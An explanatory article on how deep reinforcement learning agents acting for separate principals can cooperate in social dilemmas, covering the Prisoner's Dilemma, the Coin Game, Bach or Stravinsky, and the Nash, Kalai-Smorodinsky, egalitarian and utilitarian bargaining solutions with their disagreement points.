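# Cooperation among deep reinforcement learners in social dilemmas: agreeing on a welfare function and punishing deviations

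## Two learning agents with partly conflicting goals

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which two or more programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. If all the agents have the same goal, they only need to coordinate. If one agent's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess, they have no reason to cooperate. Most situations lie in between, and Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call these mixed-motive games in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They point out that there are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, when games are classified by how each player ranks the outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

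Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that designs and deploys it. Two principals may well design their agents separately. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, so that the systems first meet after deployment. For such cases, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, sketches a general scheme in which the principals agree on a formula for scoring outcomes, train their agents to maximise it, and have the agents punish departures from it.

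### The stochastic game

The usual model is the stochastic game, which goes back to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the positions of two robots in a warehouse. Each agent observes all or part of the state, and then both choose an action simultaneously. The state and the two actions determine a numerical reward for each agent and the probability of each possible next state.

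A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action. Here the rule is usually a trained neural network. The pair of policies the two agents play, π = (π1, π2), is the policy profile. Its value to agent 1 is the cumulative reward that agent 1 expects from it:

V1(π1, π2) = E[ r1(0) + γ·r1(1) + γ²·r1(2) + … ]

where r1(t) is agent 1's reward at step t and E is the average over all the chance involved. V2 has the same form with agent 2's rewards. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.96, a reward of −1 at every step for ever has the value −25. Researchers often multiply by 1 − γ to turn such totals back into a figure per step.

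With only one agent, the stochastic game becomes a Markov decision process, the setting of ordinary reinforcement learning. It then has a single best achievable value, and a learner can be judged by how close it comes to that value. With two agents, V1 depends on both policies, so the score describes the pair. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example of a small game in which an agent earns 6.71 against one particular opponent, because that opponent makes mistakes, but could guarantee itself only 4.74 against a competent one.

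### Equilibrium and waste in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest game in which two agents can do each other lasting damage. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) and Clifton both give it the following payoffs, with agent 1's reward first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
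| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Suppose the agents play once. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Agent 1 gets one point more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for agent 2. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a policy profile in which neither agent can raise its own value by changing its policy alone.

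Mutual defection is also wasteful, since both agents would prefer −1 to −2. A policy profile is Pareto-optimal if no other profile gives one agent more without giving the other less, so mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal. But a Pareto-optimal outcome can still be unfair. The outcome in which agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets −3 is Pareto-optimal, because any change that helps agent 2 leaves agent 1 worse off.

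A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. Clifton uses a slightly wider formal definition from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). There must also be a motive to defect, which means that at least one of greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) must be positive. In the game above, both equal 1. Chicken involves only greed, and the Stag Hunt only fear.

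When the same two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely and remember past rounds, there are infinitely many equilibria. In one, both always defect and average −2 per round. In another, both play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, and they average −1. Selfish agents can therefore cooperate in principle, but learning algorithms may not find a cooperative equilibrium.

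### Why independent learners tend to defect

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to more reward. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network, a large formula with adjustable parameters, so the agent can handle inputs as complex as the pixels of a video game. In policy-gradient methods, the network is the policy. The agent plays many episodes, and the algorithm uses the results to estimate how the agent's value would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises that value. In deep Q-learning, the network predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction.

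When two such agents learn side by side, each on its own reward, agent 1's algorithm computes at every update which small change to π1 would raise V1 if π2 stayed fixed. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is right when the other agent's policy is frozen but wrong when the other agent is learning too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this error lowers both agents' rewards. Early in training the policies are close to random, so the partner's next move hardly depends on what the agent has just done. Defection then earns an extra point now and loses almost nothing later, so both algorithms push towards it. Once both agents always defect, a small move back towards cooperation by either of them only lowers that agent's reward.

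Foerster and colleagues ran this experiment with about the simplest policies that have any memory. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one setting of these probabilities. Over 50 training runs with γ = 0.96, independent learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 per step, close to the payoff for mutual defection.

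Two learning agents can fail to cooperate even when the starting conditions favor cooperation. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) began each game as though both agents had just cooperated, with payoffs and game lengths well inside the range where human subjects learn to cooperate. Cooperation still emerged reliably only when the temptation to defect was so small that the game was no longer a dilemma. They attribute this to the equilibrium of constant defection having a larger basin of attraction, meaning that many more starting policies lead to it. They argue that simulated evolution does better because a few tit-for-tat players in a large population meet one another often enough to prosper, while each of two learners can play only the other.

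As Garrido-Merchán observes, a policy that ignores the past can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated game, because a partner's good behaviour today cannot affect how such a policy treats it tomorrow. Cooperation therefore requires memory, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium when agents have memory, and learners still fall into it. The problem does not seem confined to tiny policies. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses agents built on a seven-billion-parameter language model and trained by a standard method as the exploiters that a more careful method has to withstand.

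### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Cooperation is a single action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but outside such matrix games it is a way of behaving, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate while it learns whether to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) brought this problem into deep reinforcement learning. To apply its definition, one sorts policies into cooperative and defecting by a measure such as how often an agent attacks, plays them against each other, and enters the average results in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table satisfies the inequalities above.

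In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam at each other. An agent hit twice drops out of the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of independent deep Q-learning, agents were highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or agents that were hit stayed out for long, and much less aggressive where apples were plentiful. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn a bonus if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. Agents trained with a larger bonus hunted together more.

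Independent learners tend to defect on each other, but whether they do depends on the incentives and on which behaviour is harder to learn. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming a beam at a moving rival takes skill, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes skill. A payoff table cannot show this difference, since both games can produce Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

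### The Coin Game

Much of the later work uses another sequential dilemma, the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced. Two players, red and blue, move on a small grid (5×5 in the original) where red and blue coins appear at random. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so the pair loses 1 point overall.

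If both players chase every coin and each gets half of them, each player gains an average of ½ point per coin from its own pickups. Each also loses 2 points on the quarter of coins that are its colour but go to the other player. This loss also averages ½ point per coin, so the expected total is zero. If each player takes only coins of its own colour, each earns 1 point on half the coins and loses nothing.

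Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of networks on each agent's own reward, and the pairs converged on grabbing everything. To get cooperative policies they trained other pairs on the sum of both rewards. They then matched the two kinds over 1,000 games per pairing:

| | Partner takes only its own colour | Partner takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes only its own colour** | 68 | −56 |
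| **Player takes every coin** | 109 | 2 |

The numbers are the player's average points per game. Greed is 41 points and fear is 58, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players act by moving across a board. A player that sees only the current board cannot sustain cooperation, because the board does not show who took which coin.

Versions of the Coin Game differ slightly. The benchmark version in the software library *JaxMARL* (2023) has the same rewards, but the edges of the grid wrap around and a collected coin immediately reappears elsewhere in the same colour.

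### When there is more than one way to cooperate

In the Coin Game, cooperation has an obvious meaning. Each player takes only the coins of its own color, and the two do equally well. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that their method relies on games like this one, where all cooperative policies split the total in the same way. They set aside the question of how to share the gains in other games.

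It is false in the game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version:

| | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that expects its partner to choose B does best by choosing B, and the same holds for S. Both matching outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. Both are also Pareto-optimal, but agent 1 is better off with B and agent 2 with S. Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem when it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the principals have conflicting preferences over them.

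If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), the principals could agree to toss a coin, which seems fair to both. But the payoffs are (4, 1) for B and (2, 2) for S, so the outcomes are not symmetric. B gives the larger total, 5 against 4, while S gives equal shares and raises the lowest payoff from 1 to 2. Both choices are defensible, and bargaining theory has several rules, known as bargaining solutions, for selecting one outcome in such cases.

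Nash equilibrium does not settle the matter either, because there is a third equilibrium in which each agent randomises and chooses its own favourite two times in three. The agents then choose different options more often than the same one, and their expected rewards are 4/3 and 2/3. Each would do better if both always chose the same option, even the one it likes less. The result is worse still if agent 1 always plays B and agent 2 always plays S, each following a principle its designers can defend. Both then get nothing in every round, although neither has exploited the other.

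### Target, test and response

Any method for getting two separately built agents to cooperate must determine what goal they should pursue. The goal is obvious in the Coin Game, but choosing one is the whole difficulty in Bach or Stravinsky.

An agent also needs a way to detect deviations. It often has an incomplete view of its partner's actions, and it seldom sees the network that produced them. A blue player that takes an odd route to a blue coin does no harm, but one that drifts towards a red coin may be about to harm its partner. The agent has to tell such cases apart using the observed history, and a test that is too strict will wrongly classify cooperative partners as deviating.

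A punishment deters deviation only if the partner loses more from the punishment than it gained by deviating. Punishing usually hurts the punisher as well. If a Coin Game player responds to theft by grabbing every coin, and its partner does the same, both players' scores drop from about 68 points a game to about 2.

Stastny and colleagues combine these elements in their definition of a norm. A norm consists of the policies that comply with it, a rule for each agent that takes the history and returns "true" if a deviation has occurred and "false" otherwise, and the punishment policies that apply when the rule returns "true". If two agents have different targets, each agent's rule can flag the other's compliance as a violation, so the agents can end up punishing each other even though both were built to cooperate.

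## Four ways to divide the gains from cooperation, 1950 to 1977

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) gave economists a mathematical form for choices like the one between (4, 1) and (2, 2). He described two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to gain. He idealised them as highly rational and equally good at bargaining, with complete knowledge of each other's preferences.

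### A set of outcomes and a fallback

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set S and a disagreement point d = (d1, d2). S contains every pair of values (V1, V2) that the agents can reach by agreement, and d is the pair they expect if they fail to agree. Nash took the disagreement point as given, but choosing it for learning agents is a separate problem. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that any agreement needs both agents' consent, while either agent can bring about d alone by refusing.

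A bargaining solution takes S and d and returns one point of S. Nash meant his rule to predict what rational bargainers would do. It can also be used to recommend an outcome, as an arbitrator would, and this is closer to what two principals need when they choose a welfare function for their agents.

In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, suppose both agents see the same random signal before each round. They choose S with probability p and B otherwise, so they always match. Their values per round are

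V1 = 4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p

V2 = 1(1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p

As p goes from 0 to 1, the pair moves in a straight line from (4, 1) to (2, 2). Every point on this segment is Pareto-optimal. Let the disagreement point be (0, 0), which is what the agents get if they always choose different options.

### The four formulas

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, (V1 − d1)·(V2 − d2). The product is zero if either agent gains nothing, and it rises only when one agent's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks. In the example, the product is (4 − 2p)(1 + p) = 4 + 2p − 2p². Its slope, 2 − 4p, is zero at p = ½, so the agents toss a fair coin and get (3, 1.5). The product there is 4.5, compared with 4 at either end of the line.

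Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter small goods. In his solution, Jack hands over a pen, a toy and a knife, and Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, a larger total but a smaller product (56 instead of 60). The Nash solution therefore has a lower total gain than this alternative, but the person who gains less is better off.

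Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. It compares each agent's gain with the most that agent could have hoped for. Write V1\* and V2\* for the two highest values, which together form the ideal point. The solution is the best outcome at which both agents get the same fraction of their possible gain:

(V1 − d1) / (V1\* − d1) = (V2 − d2) / (V2\* − d2)

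Here the ideal point is (4, 2). Setting (4 − 2p)/4 equal to (1 + p)/2 gives p = ½ again, and each agent gets three quarters of its ideal value.

Clifton defines the ideal point using each agent's maximum value over all policy profiles, while the original rule counts only outcomes that leave both agents at least as well off as at the disagreement point d. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with d = (−2, −2), agent 1's ideal value is 0 under Clifton's definition and −0.5 under the original one. Both definitions lead to mutual cooperation here, but they can lead to different outcomes in an asymmetric game.

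The egalitarian solution, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, gives both agents the largest possible equal gain. Its welfare function is min{V1 − d1, V2 − d2}. In the example, agent 2 has the lower value until p reaches 1, so the agents always choose S and get (2, 2).

The utilitarian solution maximises V1 + V2. John Harsanyi published its best-known defence in 1955. He showed that if individuals and society all rank risky prospects by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights, the sum in the example is 5 − p, which is largest at p = 0, so the agents always choose B and get (4, 1). The solution does not depend on the disagreement point. If agent 2 could get 1.5 without any agreement, the utilitarian solution would still assign it 1, and agent 2 would do better to refuse.

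| Solution | How often the agents choose S | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | half the time | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | half the time | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| **Egalitarian** | always | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Utilitarian** | never | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The differences between the four welfare functions don't matter in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where all four select mutual cooperation, as Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues observe in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*.

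### The axioms

Economists compare bargaining solutions by their axioms, which are general properties that a good rule should arguably have. Five of them matter most here.

Pareto optimality rules out agreements that waste payoff. Suppose the agents follow the coin but deliberately mismatch one round in ten. They get (2.7, 1.35) when they could have had (3, 1.5), so no Pareto-optimal rule selects that agreement.

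Symmetry means that if swapping the two agents leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same value. In the version of the game with payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 3), a symmetric rule gives each agent 2.5. Nash used symmetry to express the assumption that neither side is the better bargainer.

Invariance to rescaling requires that the agreed behaviour stay the same when an agent's utility function is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it. A utility function records only an individual's own preferences, including preferences between gambles, and these changes leave all of those preferences intact. If agent 2's designer triples all its rewards, B gives (4, 3) and S gives (2, 6). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still prescribe a fair coin toss between B and S. The utilitarian solution changes from always B to always S, because the totals are now 7 and 8. The egalitarian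 solution changes from always S to S in only one round in five, which gives both agents an average of 3.6.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the solution to stay the same when other outcomes become unavailable. If the agents can no longer reach any outcome that gives agent 1 more than 3, the Nash solution is still (3, 1.5). But agent 1's ideal value falls from 4 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (2.57, 1.71), where each agent gets six sevenths of its ideal value.

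That move is a flaw only if it should matter what agent 1 might have had. Nash argued that if two people would settle on a certain bargain anyway, they should be willing to agree beforehand to ignore some of the others. But he expressed misgivings about the axiom in 1953, as Thomson (2022) recounts in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that most of the lost outcomes may have favoured one agent, which seems a good reason to adjust the bargain.

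Resource monotonicity means that nobody loses when there is more to share. We can test this by reversing the last example and restoring the outcomes above 3. Agent 2's payoff then drops from 1.71 to 1.5 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and from 1.5 to 1 under the utilitarian rule, although no option has disappeared. An agent in that position has a reason to block new joint options. Only the egalitarian solution never has this effect, and in this example it stays at (2, 2).

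The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does satisfy a weaker version, in which adding outcomes makes nobody worse off as long as both ideal values stay the same. The Nash solution does not. For example, suppose the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 10) through (7.5, 7.5) to (10, 0), with disagreement point (0, 0). The Nash solution gives each agent 7.5. If the outcome (10, 7) is added, both ideal values are still 10, but the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), and agent 2 loses half a point. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, both agents rise from 7.5 to about 7.7.

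| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pareto optimality** | yes | yes | weak form only | yes |
| **Symmetry** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Invariance to rescaling** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Independence of irrelevant alternatives** | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **Monotonicity, ideal values unchanged** | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Monotonicity, any enlargement** | no | no | yes | no |

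Clifton's claims that Kalai-Smorodinsky satisfies resource monotonicity in its full form and that the egalitarian solution is fully Pareto optimal are both too strong, as Kıbrıs makes clear. If the two outcomes were (4, 1) and (3, 2), exactly equal gains would mean (2, 2), even though (3, 2) gives agent 1 one more point and agent 2 the same. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by maximising the smaller value only among Pareto-optimal profiles. The utilitarian column also needs a caveat, because several outcomes often maximise the sum. In the symmetric game, every split between the two outcomes has a total of 5, so the rule needs a tie-breaker.

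### Why no rule satisfies all five

Nash proved that only his solution satisfies the first four axioms. His solution is not monotonic, so no rule satisfies all five.

Even without independence of irrelevant alternatives, no rule can treat identical agents fairly, avoid waste, ignore units and guarantee that nobody loses from new opportunities. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that their rule is the only one that satisfies the first three axioms and a form of monotonicity, and Alvin Roth showed in 1979 that the weak form in the table is enough. Full monotonicity implies the weak form, so any rule that satisfied it and the first three axioms would have to be Kalai-Smorodinsky, which is not fully monotonic.

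One could drop symmetry instead. Kıbrıs describes a dictatorial rule that gives one agent as much as possible and leaves the other at its disagreement value. This rule is invariant to rescaling, independent of irrelevant alternatives, fully monotonic and, in many problems, Pareto-optimal. Hardly anyone would propose it as a fair agreement, so in practice one chooses which of the other axioms to drop.

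### Comparing one agent's reward with another's

Much of the disagreement between the rules in the worked example comes from the units in which rewards are measured. If agent 2's rewards are doubled, B gives (4, 2) and S gives (2, 4), so the game is symmetric. Any rule that is Pareto-optimal, symmetric and invariant to rescaling must then give each agent 3, which is (3, 1.5) in the original units. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both meet these conditions, so they coincide here. The other two rules give different answers because they treat one point of reward as worth the same to both agents.

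This is a serious problem for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because a designer usually chooses the size of their rewards. Agent 2's designer gains under the utilitarian rule by inflating its rewards, as the tripling example shows. Under the egalitarian rule, agent 1's designer gains by shrinking its rewards. If the designer halves them, equal gains require 2 − p = 1 + p, so the agents choose S only half the time, and agent 1's true value rises from 2 to 3. Neither inflating nor shrinking an agent's rewards in this way changes the outcome under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

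These rules are still vulnerable to some misreports. Kıbrıs considers a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. The candidate wants a high rate and the Union a low one, and both get zero if the talks fail. If their payoffs are t and 1 − t, all the rules that depend on d give t = ½. If the candidate is risk-averse, with payoff √t, the Nash solution lowers the tariff to ⅓ and Kalai-Smorodinsky lowers it to about 0.38. A risk-averse party will give up more to be sure of a deal, and under both rules its opponent benefits. Kıbrıs then has each side declare its own payoff function and applies the Nash rule to the declarations. Each side does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other declares.

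Payments between the parties remove much of the conflict. Nash showed that when the parties can pay each other, and each values money in proportion to its amount, they should choose the bargain with the largest total profit and split that profit equally. If agent 1 could transfer reward points, the agents would always choose B and agent 1 would give 1.5 of its 4 points to agent 2, leaving each with 2.5. That outcome satisfies all four formulas. The Bach or Stravinsky game and the Coin Game don't allow such payments.

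### Why the feasible set has to be convex

Nash's uniqueness proof relies on S being convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of S lies inside S. Nash first rescales the values so that d is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No point in S can then have a total above 2. If one did, the line from (1, 1) to that point would lie inside S and pass through products larger than 1. All of S therefore lies on or below the line V1 + V2 = 2. Nash then encloses S in a larger, symmetric region that has this line as its edge. In that region, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing the extra outcomes cannot change the solution, so (1, 1) is also the solution for S.

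Without convexity, the first step fails. S might contain (3, 0.2), whose coordinates sum to 3.2 but multiply to only 0.6, and no symmetric region with the required edge would enclose that point.

A shared random signal makes S convex. If the agents play one policy profile with probability ½ and another otherwise, each agent's value is the average of its values under the two profiles, because V is an expectation. Both agents must see the same signal. If each tosses its own coin in the example, their choices match only half the time and their average values are (1.5, 0.75), which is worse for both than always choosing B. Clifton assumes deterministic policies for simplicity, so the signal would have to be part of what the agents observe.

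In a repeated game, taking turns gives nearly the same result. Alternating between B and S gives (3, 1.5) on average. With a discount factor of 0.96 and B first, the values per step are about (3.02, 1.49), because earlier rounds count for slightly more. The agents' memory limits how finely they can divide the gains this way. Stastny and colleagues note that policies that depend only on the previous round's actions can stay with B, stay with S or alternate. A pattern such as S in every fifth round requires a longer memory or a signal.

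Suppose the agents have no shared signal and play only once. Then always B and always S both have a product of 4, so the Nash formula ranks them equally. Kalai-Smorodinsky also ranks them equally, since each option gives one agent all of its ideal value and the other agent half of its own. Doubling agent 2's rewards makes the game symmetric, so a symmetric rule must return equal values, but without a shared signal every outcome with equal values is wasteful. Therefore, no rule that returns a single outcome can satisfy symmetry, Pareto optimality and invariance to rescaling together.

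*The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems* (Zhou, 1997) extended Nash's theory to non-convex sets. Other economists let the solution contain several outcomes and look for a principled way to narrow them down. *Proportional Nash solutions* narrows them with a second test based on the Kalai-Smorodinsky idea. That test would not help in the example, because the two outcomes are symmetric once the units are adjusted. A source of randomness that both agents can see may help principals more than a better formula would.

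### What bargainers actually do

Two bargaining games support the Nash solution without relying on its axioms. In the alternating-offers game, which Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide something until one accepts the other's proposal, and both lose from delay. Kıbrıs reports that as the players become more patient, the equilibrium division approaches the Nash solution. In 1986, Eric van Damme studied a game that is even closer to the principals' situation. Each player announces a bargaining rule, and if the two rules conflict, neither player can get more than its own rule assigned to it. The players then apply their rules again to the reduced set of outcomes, and so on. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is that both announce the Nash rule. The result depends on this procedure for resolving conflicts, which two agents already deployed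 with incompatible policies do not have.

Clifton cites experiments by Dan Felsenthal and Abraham Diskin (1982) and by James Schellenberg (1988) as evidence that human bargainers often reach agreements other than the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. These results do not show that people favour the egalitarian or the utilitarian rule instead. Stastny and colleagues, who also cite Felsenthal and Diskin, call the experimental evidence on which welfare function people prefer inconclusive.

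People also turn down agreements that would benefit them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, but Clifton notes that people tend to reject splits they consider unfair. Principals who disagree about which division is fair may therefore reach no agreement, even when every proposal would leave both better off.

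## What each side gets if there is no agreement

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions measure each principal's gains from the disagreement point, which is also the least each principal should accept. The examples so far have mostly used (0, 0), which is one of several defensible choices.

In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, every Pareto-optimal outcome satisfies V1 + 2·V2 = 6. A disagreement point (d1, d2) therefore leaves a surplus of 6 − d1 − 2·d2, and the Nash solution splits it equally in those units:

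V1 = 3 + d1/2 − d2

V2 = 3/2 + d2/2 − d1/4

The formulas hold as long as V1 stays between 2 and 4. Each extra point that agent 2 could get without a deal raises its value in the deal by half a point and lowers agent 1's by a whole point. An agent also gains when the other agent's fallback gets worse. Both principals therefore care which numbers count as the fallback, even if they are sure to reach an agreement.

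### Delay, breakdown and walking away

One way to find the right disagreement point is to model the negotiation, as Rubinstein's alternating-offers game does. Suppose the players divide a dollar, and a dollar one round later is worth only δ dollars now. Let x be the share a proposer keeps. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx now. The proposer offers exactly that much, so 1 − x = δx and x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.96, the first proposer gets 51 cents. This small advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter.

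Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this model with one in which the agents don't mind delay but talks may break down after any refusal. Suppose the risk is 10% in the Bach or Stravinsky game, and a breakdown leaves both agents with 0. In equilibrium, agent 1 proposes about (3.16, 1.42) and agent 2 proposes about (2.84, 1.58). Each responder is indifferent between accepting and refusing, since 1.42 is 90% of 1.58 and 2.84 is 90% of 3.16. The two proposals have the same product of gains, about 4.49. As the risk shrinks toward 0, both proposals approach the Nash solution, (3, 1.5), where the product is 4.5.

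Both models lead to the Nash formula, but with different disagreement points. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains which one to use. If the risk of breakdown pushes the parties to settle, d is what they get after a breakdown. If impatience pushes them to settle, d is what they get while they continue to disagree, such as the incomes of a firm and its workers during a strike. In the impatience model, the formula also favours the more patient party. When two players divide a dollar, one whose discount rate is half the other's gets two thirds.

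A party may also be able to leave and deal with someone else. Economists who study wage negotiations commonly use this outside option as the disagreement point, but in the alternating-offers model it only sets a minimum on the party's payoff, because a threat to leave isn't credible when the deal on offer is better. Suppose agent 2 could earn 1 per round with another partner. Using this as its disagreement value moves the Nash solution from (3, 1.5) to (2, 2). Treating it as an outside option changes nothing, because agent 2 already gets 1.5. An outside option worth 1.8 would move the agreement to (2.4, 1.8).

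This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. Avner Shaked showed in 1987 that if players can leave when their own offer is refused, there are several equilibria, and in some of them the threat to leave works. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a related model and also reached very different conclusions about outside options.

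What two principals get without an agreement depends on what they would do after talks fail. If both would deploy their agents anyway, the breakdown point is the rewards the agents would get without coordinating. If a principal would instead keep its agent out of the shared environment and use it elsewhere, what it would earn there is an outside option.

### When the parties choose their threats

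In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), the players choose the disagreement point d themselves. Each player first commits to a threat, which is the strategy it will play if they fail to agree. The two threats together determine d. Both players then demand a value at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

Any efficient division can be an equilibrium of the demand stage, since neither player gains by asking for more or less than the other has left. Nash narrowed these down by assuming that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As this uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium that has a chance of producing agreement approaches the Nash solution. The players can therefore predict how each pair of threats will affect the division.

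In the Bach or Stravinsky game, the formulas above show that agent 1 wants d1 − 2·d2 to be as large as possible and agent 2 wants it as small as possible. The table gives the value of this expression for each pair of threats.

| | Agent 2 threatens B | Agent 2 threatens S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 threatens B** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 threatens S** | 0 | −2 |

Agent 1 does better by threatening B whatever agent 2 threatens, and agent 2 does better by threatening S. Each therefore threatens to insist on its favourite. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the agents settle on (3, 1.5).

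The threats have to be binding. Otherwise, if talks failed and agent 2 played S in every round, agent 1 would prefer to drop its threat and play S too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend Nash's reasoning to infinitely repeated games in which the players can sign contracts, and report that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-shot setting.

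The best threats in this example are deterministic, but in other games a player may need to randomise so that its rival cannot prepare for one particular threat. Tesfatsion's *Pure Strategy Nash Bargaining Solutions* (1975) gives conditions under which an equilibrium exists without randomisation.

### The security value

Clifton defines an agent's disagreement value as what it expects to get if it deviates from the agreed policies. Because the policies are learned, this value cannot be read directly from a payoff table, and Clifton suggests two ways to measure it. One is the security value, the most the agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The other is an estimate of what the agent would get if both agents learned independently.

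An agent may be reduced to its security value if its partner punishes a deviation as harshly as possible. The payoff from independent learning is closer to what an agent gets when the principals never agree at all. The two values are nearly equal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent can guarantee itself −2 per round by defecting and Foerster and colleagues' independent learners averaged −1.98.

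One can estimate agent 1's security value by training agent 1 on its own reward against an opponent trained on the negative of that reward. The opponent learns to harm agent 1 as much as possible. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché train a network this way, but use it to punish defectors rather than to measure a disagreement point.

Imperfect training can make the estimated security value too high, if the opponent has not found the most harmful policy, or too low, if agent 1 has not learned to defend itself. Even a correct estimate may poorly predict what agent 1 would get without an agreement, because it assumes that the other agent will do harm however much reward it loses by doing so. In Gathering, such an opponent would shoot at its rival even when it could be collecting apples. If the principals use the security value as d, an agent that is easy to harm gets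 a less favorable agreement, even if nobody would have harmed it.

The result also depends on whether policies are deterministic, as in Clifton's sketch, or random. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, an opponent that knows an agent's deterministic policy can always choose the other option, so each agent is guaranteed only 0. If agent 1 instead chooses B with probability q, it expects 4q if agent 2 chooses B and 2(1 − q) if agent 2 chooses S. These are equal at q = 1/3, so agent 1 can guarantee itself an average of 4/3 by choosing S, agent 2's favourite, two times in three. Similarly, agent 2 can guarantee itself an average of 2/3 by choosing B, agent 1's favourite, two times in three.

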